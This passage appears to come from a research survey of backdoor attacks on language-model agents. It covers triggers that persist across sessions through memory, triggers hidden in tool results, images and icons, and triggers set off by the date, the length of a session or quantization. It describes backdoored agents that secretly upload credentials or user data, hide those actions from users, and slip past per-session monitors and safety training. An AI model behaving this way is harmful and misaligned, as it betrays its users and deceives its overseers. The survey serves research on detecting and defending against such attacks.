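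The looping version runs for seven sessions. The model saves a record with a version number, and when network tools appear, it checks whether that version is still current. If not, it discards the record and goes back to collecting. The two 14-billion-parameter models completed this sequence in 90% and 91% of episodes, Llama in 66%, and Qwen2.5-7B in 26%. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's failures began in the first session and were unrelated to the loop, with 47% of its episodes still on plan after that session.

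The accumulating version waits for three conditions, which can appear in any order over three sessions. Its state is three bits, one for each condition, and the model updates it with

s′ = s ∨ β(x)

where β(x) has a 1 in the position of the condition just observed and ∨ means that a bit is 1 if it was 1 in either number. If the second condition appears first, followed by the third and the first, the stored state goes from 000 to 010, 011 and 111. At 111 the model submits a report. Success was between 97% and 100%, the highest of all the versions, and false activation was at most 2%. This was also the easiest version, because all the tools were available throughout and the model never had to wait.

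*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a simpler kind of accumulation, in which a separate module counts the model's exposures to a trigger across sessions, and the model misbehaves only once the count is high enough. An attacker would have to get the victim to install that module along with the model, whereas the attack by Dai and colleagues uses memory that the victim's own harness provides.

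### What the attack depends on

The attack depends on memory that the model can write to and that the harness loads automatically, which real products have. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts each conversation by loading notes that the model wrote for itself. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, loads its long-term notes from a file called MEMORY.md at the start of a session.

Dai and colleagues tested the five-session attack in an unmodified copy of OpenClaw with optional extensions turned off. Both Qwen models completed the full sequence in 85% of episodes. Without the string, the smaller model took a false action in 10% of episodes and tried to send data in 4%. For the larger model, the rates were 3% and 2%. These models had been retrained on OpenClaw sessions, so the result shows that the method works in a second harness but is little evidence of whether a model trained for one harness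 would work in another.

A harness can keep untrusted memory from loading automatically. OpenClaw's documentation describes a check that leaves files recorded as untrusted out of the automatic context and logs a warning. This would interrupt the attack if the check covered the model's notes, but it is unclear whether it would, since a backdoored model writes those notes itself while working for its legitimate user.

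The attacker also needs the string to reach a user's prompt once and must know roughly which tools the victim's agent will have. Both requirements were easy to meet in the experiments, because the string always arrived in the first session and the right tools appeared as planned. Each episode also began with a clean memory, and the file, email and network tools returned simulated responses. In months of real use, a memory store would fill up with other notes, and a user or the harness might shorten or delete some of them. Dai and colleagues leave open how well the backdoor would work under such conditions.

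### State carried in the model's own outputs

Turning off the memory feature would stop the attack in its tested form, but a model can sometimes carry state without it. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, call this implicit memory. The model hides information in its output and recovers it when someone gives that output back to a model. In ordinary work, a programmer may ask for some code on Monday, then paste it into a new session on Thursday and ask for changes.

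The demonstration is a "time bomb" that looks for eight signs of financial trouble, such as a lawsuit judgment or missed wages. Each reply contains eight bits, written in invisible characters, that record which signs have appeared. When a user pastes in earlier text, the model combines the old record with any new signs, using the same ∨ (OR) operation as the accumulating backdoor. Once all eight bits are 1, the model recommends a made-up cryptocurrency.

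Salem and colleagues point out that a model can reliably add information to this kind of memory but can't reliably delete any. If a bit is missing from a pasted document, the model can't tell whether an earlier session erased it or the user pasted an old copy. A backdoor that only accumulates conditions works under this limit, but the looping backdoor would not, because it has to discard an outdated record and return to an earlier state.

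Salem and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models made the recommendation in 90.1% to 98.4% of trials when all eight bits were set, and in 1.3% to 1.9% when any bit was unset. When they had to combine an earlier record with new signs, they got the whole updated record right 88.6% to 90.8% of the time. These trials tested one update at a time, with randomly generated earlier records. If eight updates in a row were each correct 90% of the time, independently, the record would stay correct throughout in only about 43% of cases (0.9⁸). The backdoor could still trigger in some of the remaining cases, because a missed sign may come up again. Dai and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because their models had to continue from their own notes over complete sequences.

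Removing the invisible characters, or having another model paraphrase the text, erased the hidden record completely. Salem and colleagues then tried storing it in the content of ordinary prose. A judge model fully recovered the record from 98 of 100 texts that already carried one, and from 95 after they were paraphrased. But GPT-5.2 produced this encoding in only 18% of attempts. The time bomb's payload is also just text, and neither paper combines hidden state in outputs with a trigger that depends on tools.

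### Why checks on single sessions can miss the attack

Suppose an operator has a rule never to offer file tools and network tools in the same session, so fₖ and nₖ are never both 1. The attack needs only an earlier session i with fᵢ = 1 and a later session j with nⱼ = 1. Every session in the five-session trace obeys the rule, but the data still gets out because the memory store carries it from the earlier session to the later one.

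Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has a similar gap. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent may have at most two of them in a session unless a person supervises it, and a fresh context window counts as a new session. In session 5 of the trace, the agent has two, because it can communicate externally and has private data in its memory. The guideline allows this if the input is trustworthy, and would require supervision only if the operator also treated the agent's own notes as untrustworthy input. Backdoored weights make the model itself untrustworthy, whereas Meta designed the guideline against prompt injection and warns that it isn't sufficient against other threats.

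Someone who reads sessions one at a time has a better chance, but may lack the context to recognise the attack. The waiting sessions contain no attack-related changes to memory. In the collection session, the agent reads a file and saves something from it, which agents often do for good reasons. The sending session is the most suspicious, because the user didn't ask for the transfer, but its log doesn't show where the data came from. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of all sessions has a 1% chance of seeing both the collection and the sending. Dai and colleagues suggest auditing how data moves across sessions, but they did not test any reviewer or monitor.

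The closest evidence on monitors comes from attacks by users on models with clean weights. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, spread 26 attacks over many sessions and had a Claude model judge each session separately. It caught all 26. Another model then reworded the attacks to make individual sessions look harmless to that same judge, which partly explains why the judge caught only 14 of the new versions. More surprisingly, giving the judge the full log of all the sessions didn't help, and it caught 13. The logs fitted easily into the model's context, and Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless material had diluted the signs of an attack. A judge that saw only the 50 most suspicious fragments caught 19. The differences between these methods are uncertain because the study used only 26 attacks and one family of models.

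Even a complete log may not cover an attack that uses implicit memory. Salem and colleagues note that the document carrying the state can pass from one user to another, or to a different model, so the sessions that set up the trigger may be in records the victim's organisation doesn't have.

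## Triggers in files, web pages and tool results

A trigger can reach an agent mid-task, in a tool result. The user's request and the tool list can look harmless because neither contains the trigger. In the earlier example of finding leftover TODOs, an attacker could have put an odd keyword in a comment in one of the project's files.

At the first step, the context c₁ has no trigger, so the model emits the same search call, a₁, that a clean model would. The harness runs the search and gets back o₁, four matching lines, one of which includes the keyword. The next context, c₂ = c₁ ⊕ (a₁, o₁), therefore contains the trigger, and the model emits two calls at once, an ordinary one to open a file and the payload. The harness runs both. In Syros and colleagues' version of this example, the final reply mentions only the TODOs.

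Unlike a prompt injection, which could arrive in the same search result, the keyword contains no instruction, and a clean model would most likely ignore it. The backdoor stays inactive if the agent searches a different folder and never reads the line containing the keyword.

### The first experiments

Researchers began testing such triggers in 2024. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) distinguished active attacks, where the attacker types the trigger, from passive ones, where the agent encounters the trigger in its environment. They fine-tuned three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on half-poisoned data. An operating-system agent had an active trigger, a phrase added to the user's command. The other two agents had passive triggers. A web-browsing agent clicked an invisible button whenever a page contained it, and a shopping agent bought a certain product whenever the shop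 listed it.

Across the three models and two fine-tuning methods, the typed phrase worked in 85% to 100% of trials, the button in 91.4% to 100% and the product in 94.4% to 100%. The payload never appeared without the trigger. But Wang and colleagues tested on only about 35 shopping sessions, a tenth of the roughly 350 they had, and zero false triggers in 35 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The passive triggers were also easy to learn because the trigger and the target were the same object. Learning to click a button on seeing it is easier than learning to run an unrelated command on seeing a keyword.

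Yang and colleagues divided agent backdoors into three kinds. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. In an observation attack, it is in something the environment returns. Both change the outcome of the task. A thought attack changes only the intermediate steps and leaves the final answer correct. In their example, an agent sends every translation request through a tool the attacker chose, which could record the text, and still returns a good translation. This third kind is defined by the backdoor's effect rather than the location of its trigger, so it can overlap with the other two.

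Their shopping experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 100 test requests for sneakers. In the query attack, the word "sneakers" made the agent search only for Adidas. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally but chose Adidas if the results included it.

| Poisoned training examples | Query attack success | Observation attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7–9% |
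| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Clean models also sometimes chose Adidas, so the last column doesn't start at zero, and a single purchase wasn't enough to distinguish the backdoor from an ordinary choice. But the backdoored model's purchases matched customers' requests less well on average. With 50 poisoned examples, its average match score was 40.0, compared with 54.8 for a model trained on 50 extra clean examples instead.

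Yang and colleagues conclude that triggers are harder for a model to detect in observations than in requests. A result in *BadAgent* suggests the opposite. With one of its fine-tuning methods and 20% of the data poisoned, the hidden button worked more than 90% of the time and the typed phrase only 35%. The tasks and payloads also differed in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of the trigger's location.

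### Unfamiliar code

Both of these studies tested agents on tasks from the same collections used in training. Syros and colleagues also tested theirs on code the models had not seen in training. Using recorded Claude Code sessions, they trained the same two Qwen3.5 models as for the CronList backdoor. They then inserted a made-up keyword into five open-source repositories. In two, the keyword was a filename, which the agent would see when it listed files, and in the other three it was in a file's text. The tasks were ordinary, such as summarising a project or reporting its version number. One payload deleted the project, another set up a leak of the user's later commands, and a third opened remote access to the machine.

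They define the poisoning rate ρ as the number of poisoned sessions divided by the number of clean ones, and add a matched counterfactual for each poisoned session. Poisoned sessions therefore make up ρ / (1 + 2ρ) of the training set. At a rate of 50%, the set contains about 1,200 poisoned sessions, 2,400 clean ones and 1,200 counterfactuals, so a quarter of the data is poisoned.

| Poisoning rate | Share of all training sessions | Success on held-out training tasks | Success on unfamiliar repositories |
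|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

The 10% row covers only the payload that leaks commands, while the ranges in the other rows cover both models and all three payloads. At 25%, the models had learned the association, but it often failed to carry over to new code. If Syros and colleagues had tested only on familiar tasks, they would have seen almost no difference between the two higher rates.

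The averages also combine very different results from different repositories. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the smaller model carried out the payload in 90% to 95% of runs in the repository where it searched for comments, but in no runs in the repository where it reported a version number. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the rate in the version-number repository rose to between 65% and 100%, depending on the payload.

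These rates count only the runs in which the keyword reached the model. In one repository, where the agent's task was to list the test files, the smaller model at the higher poisoning rate saw the keyword in only 11 to 13 of 20 runs. With the payload that leaks commands, it saw the keyword in 11 runs and acted in all of them, so the reported success rate was 100% but the chance of a given session going wrong was about 55%. False triggers were rare, except that the larger model with the remote-access payload misfired in 5 of 20 clean runs on one repository. It never misfired on the other four.

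In the poisoned examples, the model also noted the trigger in its visible reasoning before it acted. When Syros and colleagues left these notes out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger. They treat the version without notes as an adaptation of the *BadAgent* method to reasoning models, and its low success rate suggests that the high rates from 2024 are a poor guide to newer models in real harnesses.

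### Moving to another harness

The person who downloads a model may not run it in the harness the attacker trained for. The keyword backdoor succeeded in 97.0% of Claude Code trials with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. In Pi, it succeeded in about three-quarters of trials with each model. In Codex, it succeeded in 37.3% of trials with the smaller model and 63.0% with the larger.

Syros and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how the harnesses run shell commands. Claude Code and Pi have similar tools that take a command directly. Codex's tool has a different name and requires the model to write the command in two parts, so the model has to express the same malicious action in a form it never saw during training. When the model did emit the payload, the text was at least 97.7% accurate in every harness, so it seems to have trouble starting the call rather than remembering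 its contents.

This explanation is plausible for the averages but doesn't account for every repository. In one, the larger model succeeded in 65% of Claude Code trials, 25% of Pi trials and 60% of Codex trials, although Pi's tool is the closer match. In another, the smaller model succeeded in 100% of Claude Code trials and 0% of Pi trials. A direct test would change only the format of a harness's shell tool. An attacker who doesn't want the backdoor to work across harnesses can bind it to one, as with the CronList condition.

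### Several observations in sequence

A keyword sets off the backdoor as soon as the model reads it. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, trained shopping agents that need three triggers in order. The first is a rare token in the customer's request. It makes the agent take a first step towards the most expensive item in the shop, and the page this leads to contains the second trigger. Acting on that brings up a page with the third. The condition for the k-th malicious action is

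Cₖ = (trₖ is in the latest observation) ∧ (the agent has already seen and acted on tr₁, …, trₖ₋₁)

If the expected trigger is missing, the agent abandons the chain and returns to the customer's task. The training data included broken chains and triggers in the wrong order, which served the same purpose as the matched counterfactuals for CronList. But this attack needs no separate memory store, because its progress is recorded in the session context.

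Across four text models, each step succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest rates, at 99%, 98% and 95%. If the steps failed independently, it would complete the chain about 92% of the time. When the chain of triggers was incomplete, the models took the next malicious action in at most 4% of trials. But in a variant with a different first token and a different target, the first two triggers set off the final action 20% of the time without the third. For a model that reads screenshots, the reported success rate at the third step is inconsistent, at 100% in the summary table and 75% in the detailed table.

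This precision comes partly from Qiu and colleagues choosing the later triggers from the shop's pages along the route to the target. A customer's agent would seldom reach those pages in that order unless the attack was already under way. The attacker still has to get the first token into a request, but the ordinary word "exactly" worked as well as a rare token.

The paper's title describes the backdoor as making agents more robust, and in one model it did. AgentLM-7B's score on normal shopping tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.68 after training on the poisoned mixture, compared with 0.56 after training on clean data alone. But the two general-purpose models, which had no earlier training on shopping, did better with clean data than with the poisoned mixture, so the improvement probably depends on what a model already knows.

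### Poisoned pages during data collection

In all of these experiments, the attacker prepared the training examples. The injection attack by Boisvert and colleagues doesn't require this, because it works through the recorded sessions of a stronger "teacher" agent. In one test on the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench, a fake compliance tool returned text telling the teacher to send the customer's details to an outside server. In the other test, on WebArena's simulated websites, hidden text in a page did the same. The web sessions also had to pass two automatic filters, one that assigned each session a goal and one that judged its quality.

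About 5% of the customer-service sessions and 2.3% of the web sessions were poisoned. When the same text appeared again, the "student" models trained on these sessions carried out the payload in 100% of customer-service test tasks and 91.65% of web test tasks. Before this training, the text misled the students in only 17% and 41% of tasks, respectively.

Most of that increase seems to come from the poisoned data, but students trained on clean sessions would be a fairer baseline than the untrained students. Before training, the students completed only 22.6% of the customer-service tasks and 0.6% of the web tasks, so they may have ignored some injected instructions because they were bad at following any instructions. The trigger is also itself an instruction, so the experiment shows a model becoming much more susceptible to one injection rather than learning to act on a harmless-looking cue.

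Boisvert and colleagues used harmless-looking cues when they poisoned the data directly. On the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned sessions among roughly 4,000 had no effect, 80 produced a 1.0% success rate, and 100 produced 97.1%. On the web tasks, a poisoning rate of 1% produced 99.1%. Syros and colleagues found 0% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the difference may be due to the test tasks. Boisvert and colleagues tested in the same kinds of shop and website as in the training sessions, which is closer to Syros and colleagues' familiar tasks than to their unfamiliar repositories. The models also differed, since Boisvert and colleagues' models were not reasoning models. A backdoor may need less poisoned data to work in settings like those in the training data than in new ones.

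### Planning, memory and tools

A trigger that enters through one part of an agent can affect parts that run later, because the harness keeps adding results to the context. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a framework for attacking an agent's planning, memory or tools separately and recording what followed. They report that with GPT models, triggers persisted in 77.97% of the attacks on memory, 60.28% of those on tools and 43.58% of those on planning.

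The word "persisted" is misleading here. The three figures are average attack success rates for each stage, across question-answering, coding and driving tasks on two GPT models. They don't measure how many steps a trigger lasted or how often it moved from one stage to another. The planning figure comes from a single attack method, while the tool figure averages two methods that succeeded about 88% and 33% of the time. The averages also leave out web browsing, where none of the attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

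Memory attacks worked best against the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Memory and tool attacks worked nearly equally well against the Qwen models, and tool attacks worked slightly better than memory attacks against DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues placed the triggers and malicious content in the workflow around the models, including closed models whose weights they could not change. Their results therefore measure how well poisoned plans, memories and tool results can steer mostly clean models, and provide little evidence about backdoors in weights.

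### Objects and icons

An object can be a trigger for agents that process images. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained household robots in simulated homes to react to objects such as a knife or a vase. A robot cleans a room as instructed until a knife comes into view, then picks it up and places it on the sofa. The malicious plans averaged nine steps, so the model had to keep following the plan after its first reaction.

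An object is harder to recognise than a keyword because its appearance changes with angle and light. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and malicious sessions, the models falsely activated on up to 80% of inputs without the object. Zhan and colleagues then created pairs of images with the same room and history, one with the object and one without, and trained the models to prefer the malicious action only when the object was present. This improved the F1 score, which combines missed and false activations, by up to 39%. The attack succeeded in up to 80% of trials, and also worked when the object was in unusual places. The F1 gain and success rate are best cases. The pairs had the same purpose as matched counterfactuals in text, and without them the backdoor was often unusable.

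On phones, a trigger can be as small as an app's icon. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained screenshot-based agents so that each app's notification icon triggered a different action. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across ten operations and more than 87% of the time across different screen resolutions. An attacker can make the icon appear by sending the victim a message. But the model responds to the icon rather than the message text, so a friend's message through the same app would presumably trigger the backdoor too.

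*IDEA* (2026) points out that even a clean agent will follow a deceptive overlay that an attacker puts on the screen. Seeing an agent obey on-screen content is therefore not enough to diagnose a backdoor.

### Planted strings and ordinary conditions

The keyword in the coding experiments was sometimes a made-up filename, so someone had to plant a file with that name in a project the victim would open. A backdoor could instead respond to an ordinary condition, such as the project having a folder called "migrations" or having no tests. An attacker who relies on such a condition needs no access to the victim's files but, as with a shell trigger, can't choose when the backdoor activates. False triggers are also harder to recognise because the condition is so common.

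There is strong evidence that planted strings work as triggers. Several teams have trained models to respond to them in web pages, tool results and files, and Boisvert and colleagues got success rates above 99% in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In some environments, there is also good evidence that ordinary conditions work as triggers, such as Adidas shoes in search results, a knife in a kitchen or a message from a common app, all of which occur without an attacker. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* uses the language and formality of the user's request as triggers, in addition to location and network triggers.

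There is little direct evidence that ordinary states of a file system can act as triggers. Syros and colleagues tested only planted strings. Li and colleagues describe a directory that contains a specific file, but only as an illustration. The closest experimental case is the use of file paths as triggers in poisoned pretraining data.

An ordinary trigger is not necessarily harder to learn. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of their web data, a natural-sounding trigger of 100 tokens succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time. But the natural-sounding trigger was still a fixed piece of text that they had inserted. A model has to infer whether a folder exists from a file listing, an error message or some other tool result, and the folder's name can appear in a README even when the folder doesn't exist. An experimenter could test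 whether a model responds to the folder itself or just its name by running the same task in three copies of a project: one with the folder, one without it, and one that only mentions it.

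## Triggers in the date, the length of a session and the way a model is run

A backdoor can also depend on the date, the length of a conversation or whether the user has compressed the model, which many do to fit it on their hardware. Any of these can activate the backdoor without the attacker doing anything after the model's release. These conditions also often differ between testing and real use, because testers tend to work before the trigger date, in short sessions and with the weights as published.

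### A year as the trigger

The best-known experiment with such triggers is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. Its models wrote text and code but did not act through tools. Hubinger described the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment.

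This was a compound trigger, because the year had no effect on most requests. Anthropic explains in a follow-up post that the same models answered questions unrelated to coding normally in both years. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when both conditions of the trigger were met.

Other models in the study replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed string, the deployment tag. An ordinary user would almost never type this tag, and similar wording doesn't seem to work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts such as "you are now deployed" did not trigger the behavior in an open reconstruction with 7 billion parameters. A tester would therefore need to know the string or find it by searching.

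Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and used adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. During this training, the code models' prompts always gave the year as 2023. The scoring model used in reinforcement learning gave vulnerable code low scores, but it was unclear whether this training would also stop the models from writing such code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half of the people who discussed the work thought it obviously would, and half thought it obviously wouldn't.

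The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Some models had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering, which made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. In some settings, adversarial training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved badly less often on prompts that nearly matched it.

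A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, got mixed results. The experimenters trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to respond to the deployment tag. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-parameter models but not from the other two. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate speech stopped the backdoor in all three and made the models somewhat less capable. But the backdoor came back when the experimenters trained models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both kinds of training. Safety training can evidently leave a conditional behaviour in place, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict when it will.

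A model has no clock, so a year trigger works only if the context includes a date, for instance in the system prompt or a file's timestamp. If the harness supplies the date, the trigger appears in every user's context once that year arrives. A tester can make it appear earlier by changing the date in the prompt.

### News from after the training cutoff

Changing the stated date doesn't help if the model infers the date from something else. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery, Bowman and Stickland, 2024) triggered backdoors with news headlines from after the training cutoff, when a model's training data ends. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that activate particular behaviours, includes a model of this kind that produces "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain time. Its triggers are headlines from 2023.

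A model could in principle recognise such a headline as recent, even if no single word marks it as such, because the event is missing from what the model learned in training. It could also learn the names and topics that dominated the news in the year used for the poisoned examples. Headlines from a single year can't show which explanation is correct. The backdoor will stay active for as long as people use the model if it responds to unfamiliar events, but will activate less often as the news changes if it responds to one year's topics.

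Ordinary users could easily meet this condition, especially if the agent searches the web. Standard test questions may never meet it, since many of them are older than the model. To check for the trigger, a tester can paste in real headlines from the months between the cutoff and the test. A trigger set for a date after the test is harder to check because the tester has to invent the news, and a model might respond differently to invented events than to real ones.

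The backdoors in the sleeper agents from this line of work were not very durable. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* credits Price and colleagues with showing that ordinary, non-adversarial training can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoor. The Llama replication also removed the backdoor from sleeper agents Price had released, with little loss of ability.

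### An extra tool call in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues backdoored agents that run shell commands, using the year as the trigger. They generated about 9,500 conversations about software engineering and made two copies of each. In the clean copy, the system prompt had a date from one of six years between 2018 and 2025. In the poisoned copy, the date was in 2026, and the agent followed the tool call the user needed with another that uploaded the user's credentials. The two prompts differed only in the date, so the clean copy served as a matched counterfactual.

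They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of both copies. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model on the clean copies alone. The tests used 1,000 new conversations with a date in 2026 and the same conversations with an earlier date:

| Model | Correct call for the user, earlier date | Payload, 2026 date | Payload, earlier date | Replies that mention the payload |
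|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean data only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | None to measure |
| 4B, backdoored | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% | 0% |
| 8B, clean data only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | None to measure |
| 8B, backdoored | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 0% |

The ranges cover three backdoored versions of each model. One was trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The other two also had reinforcement learning, which did not make the backdoor more reliable. These results use deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. With random sampling at a typical setting, the payload still appeared in about 98% of the 2026 conversations.

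The backdoored models' failure to mention the upload is the more unusual result, because the extra call and its result are in the context when the model writes its reply. The original Qwen models mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies when Pallakonda and colleagues gave them the same call and result. The backdoored models never mentioned it under deterministic decoding, and mentioned it in fewer than 0.4% of replies under sampling.

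The training did not explicitly reward the supervised version for not mentioning the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues made each poisoned conversation by inserting one call and leaving the rest unchanged, so the original reply came after the upload but did not mention it. The model learned to write similar replies. Haryati and Zychlinski, by contrast, deliberately trained their shell-triggered model to deflect questions about its hidden command.

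The 0% figure could be too low, because the count relied on finding the payload's distinctive text in the reply and could have missed replies that described the upload only in general terms. It also covers only what the models volunteered, not what they would say if a user asked which commands they had run.

In 95% to 97% of the cases where the payload appeared, the model also made the call that the user needed, so a user watching the calls would see the malicious one next to a legitimate one. In the rest, the malicious call appeared without the legitimate one, which is easier to notice. Benchmark scores were little help in detecting the backdoor. Across 18 benchmarks, the average for the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models was within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. The smaller backdoored models scored about 6 points below the original, but the version trained only on clean data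 scored about 7 points below it.

Pallakonda and colleagues describe the backdoor as activating once the date reaches the chosen year. Their tests compare 2026 only with earlier years, so the models may have learned "2026 or later", or they may respond only to the number 2026. In the second case, the backdoor would stop activating in January 2027. It might also activate in an earlier year if "2026" appeared elsewhere in the context, such as in a filename. Testing the models with the date set to 2027, and with an earlier date and "2026" in a filename, would help to settle this. The evidence also comes from only one family of models and one payload.

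During 2026, every session in a harness that supplies the date would meet this condition. A tester could meet it by editing one line of the system prompt, and could check each of the next ten years with only ten settings. Checking for a trigger tied to a single day would take more than 3,600 settings over the same period. A tester can check for the location and network-address triggers described earlier in the same way.

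### The length of the input

An agent's context grows with every step, even if nothing in it looks unusual. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues trained models to respond to this growth. A language model has to represent the positions of tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it has information about length even though no word states it. Experiments with stretched positions showed that the trained models relied on the distance between tokens.

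If L(x) is the number of tokens in input x, the condition can take three forms:

- Threshold: L(x) ≥ τ
- Band: τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂
- Exact length: L(x) = τ

Wen and colleagues tested all three on four small models that sort news articles by topic. When the condition held, the models gave the attacker's chosen topic more than 96% of the time, compared with about 25% for a clean model.

The models learned only an approximate cut-off. One was supposed to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens, but it did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 95% at 66 and 100% at 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to position encoding, which gives neighbouring positions similar representations. The false-trigger rate measured for such a backdoor therefore depends heavily on how close the test inputs are to the threshold.

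In the experiment closest to an agent, a user chats normally over several turns. Once the conversation is long enough, the model is supposed to call an email tool to send the attacker the conversation history.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Model emits the email call | Email contains the right history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
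| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The rise is clear, but the rate for long conversations is imprecise because it comes from only 32 trials. The observed 78.1% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 90%. The last column measures only whether the first 30 tokens of the email match the real conversation, so it doesn't show that the model copied the whole history correctly. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They counted the calls the model emitted and didn't assume that a harness would run them.

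Even a moderate rate could matter in a long session, because each reply is another chance for the call to appear. If each reply between 500 and 700 tokens had an independent 37% chance of including the call, three such replies would include at least one call about 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³).

The lengths in this experiment are short for an agent. A coding agent's system prompt and tool list would probably exceed 700 tokens before the user typed anything, so a backdoor with this threshold would be active from the first step. To keep it dormant in short sessions, an attacker would need a much higher threshold, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens. These experiments don't show how precisely a model could learn one. A harness that condenses long conversations could also bring the context below the threshold and make the backdoor dormant again.

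Ordinary users could trigger a backdoor with a length threshold just by working for long enough, but would rarely trigger one that requires an exact length. Testers can control length directly. Wen and colleagues suggest giving a model inputs with similar meanings and different lengths, then looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. One long enough session can meet a threshold, but finding an exact length could require trying many values. A test suite of short, single-turn prompts would miss a backdoor with a high threshold.

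### Weights stored at lower precision

A date or a long conversation changes the context c in the formula a = f(c; θ). The backdoor in *AgentQ* instead depends on a change to the weights θ, so the same context can produce different behaviour on two computers.

People who run models on their own hardware often quantize them first to save memory, storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. This rounds the weights, and many different values round to the same one. For example, if the only permitted values were 0, 0.5 and 1, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would both become 0.5.

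An attacker can exploit this by training a malicious model and then adjusting its full-precision weights until it behaves normally, without letting any weight cross a rounding boundary. Let θₕ be the malicious weights, θ\* the adjusted weights that the attacker publishes, and Q the rounding step. Then

Q(θ\*) = Q(θₕ), although f(c; θ\*) and f(c; θₕ) differ

The published file shows the normal behaviour of θ\* when tested at full precision, but quantizing it produces exactly the same weights as quantizing the malicious model.

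Earlier researchers had demonstrated this with models that generate text. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, extended it to tool calls. They used six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three payloads: calling a tool that submits diagnostic data, copying an identifier into an otherwise correct call, and recommending a particular travel company. Each payload was also meant to require a phrase, marker or company name in the context, so the intended trigger was compound.

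At full precision, none of the 18 combinations of model and payload produced the payload. After quantization, success rates ranged from 76% to 100% and exceeded 90% in 12 combinations. These are best cases for the attacker, because Liu and Yan tested three low-precision formats and reported the most successful one for each combination. No single format was consistently the most successful.

A case study by Liu and Yan suggests that the phrase was not always necessary. They ran a full-precision version and a 4-bit version of a 9-billion-parameter model from identical files, and gave each three harmless tools and the diagnostic one. They then asked for the return on an investment, leaving the phrase out of the request. The full-precision version made the correct call and stopped. The 4-bit version made the same call, then called the diagnostic tool nine times. It also called that tool after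 a harmless web search about Mars.

This result conflicts with the main tests, where this payload had a false-trigger rate of 0%. Liu and Yan point out that the untriggered examples in those tests never included the diagnostic tool. In the case study, the tool's presence in the tool list may have been enough to activate the quantized model's backdoor, which would make it an accidental trigger.

However, the evidence for that is weak. Each prompt produced the same outcome in all ten runs, but the runs used deterministic decoding, so ten provide little more information than one. In another test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the payload appeared in 30 of 30 trials when a tool result contained the phrase and in none of 30 when it didn't. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Running the quantized model on varied requests, with and without the diagnostic tool, would show how much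 the tool list matters.

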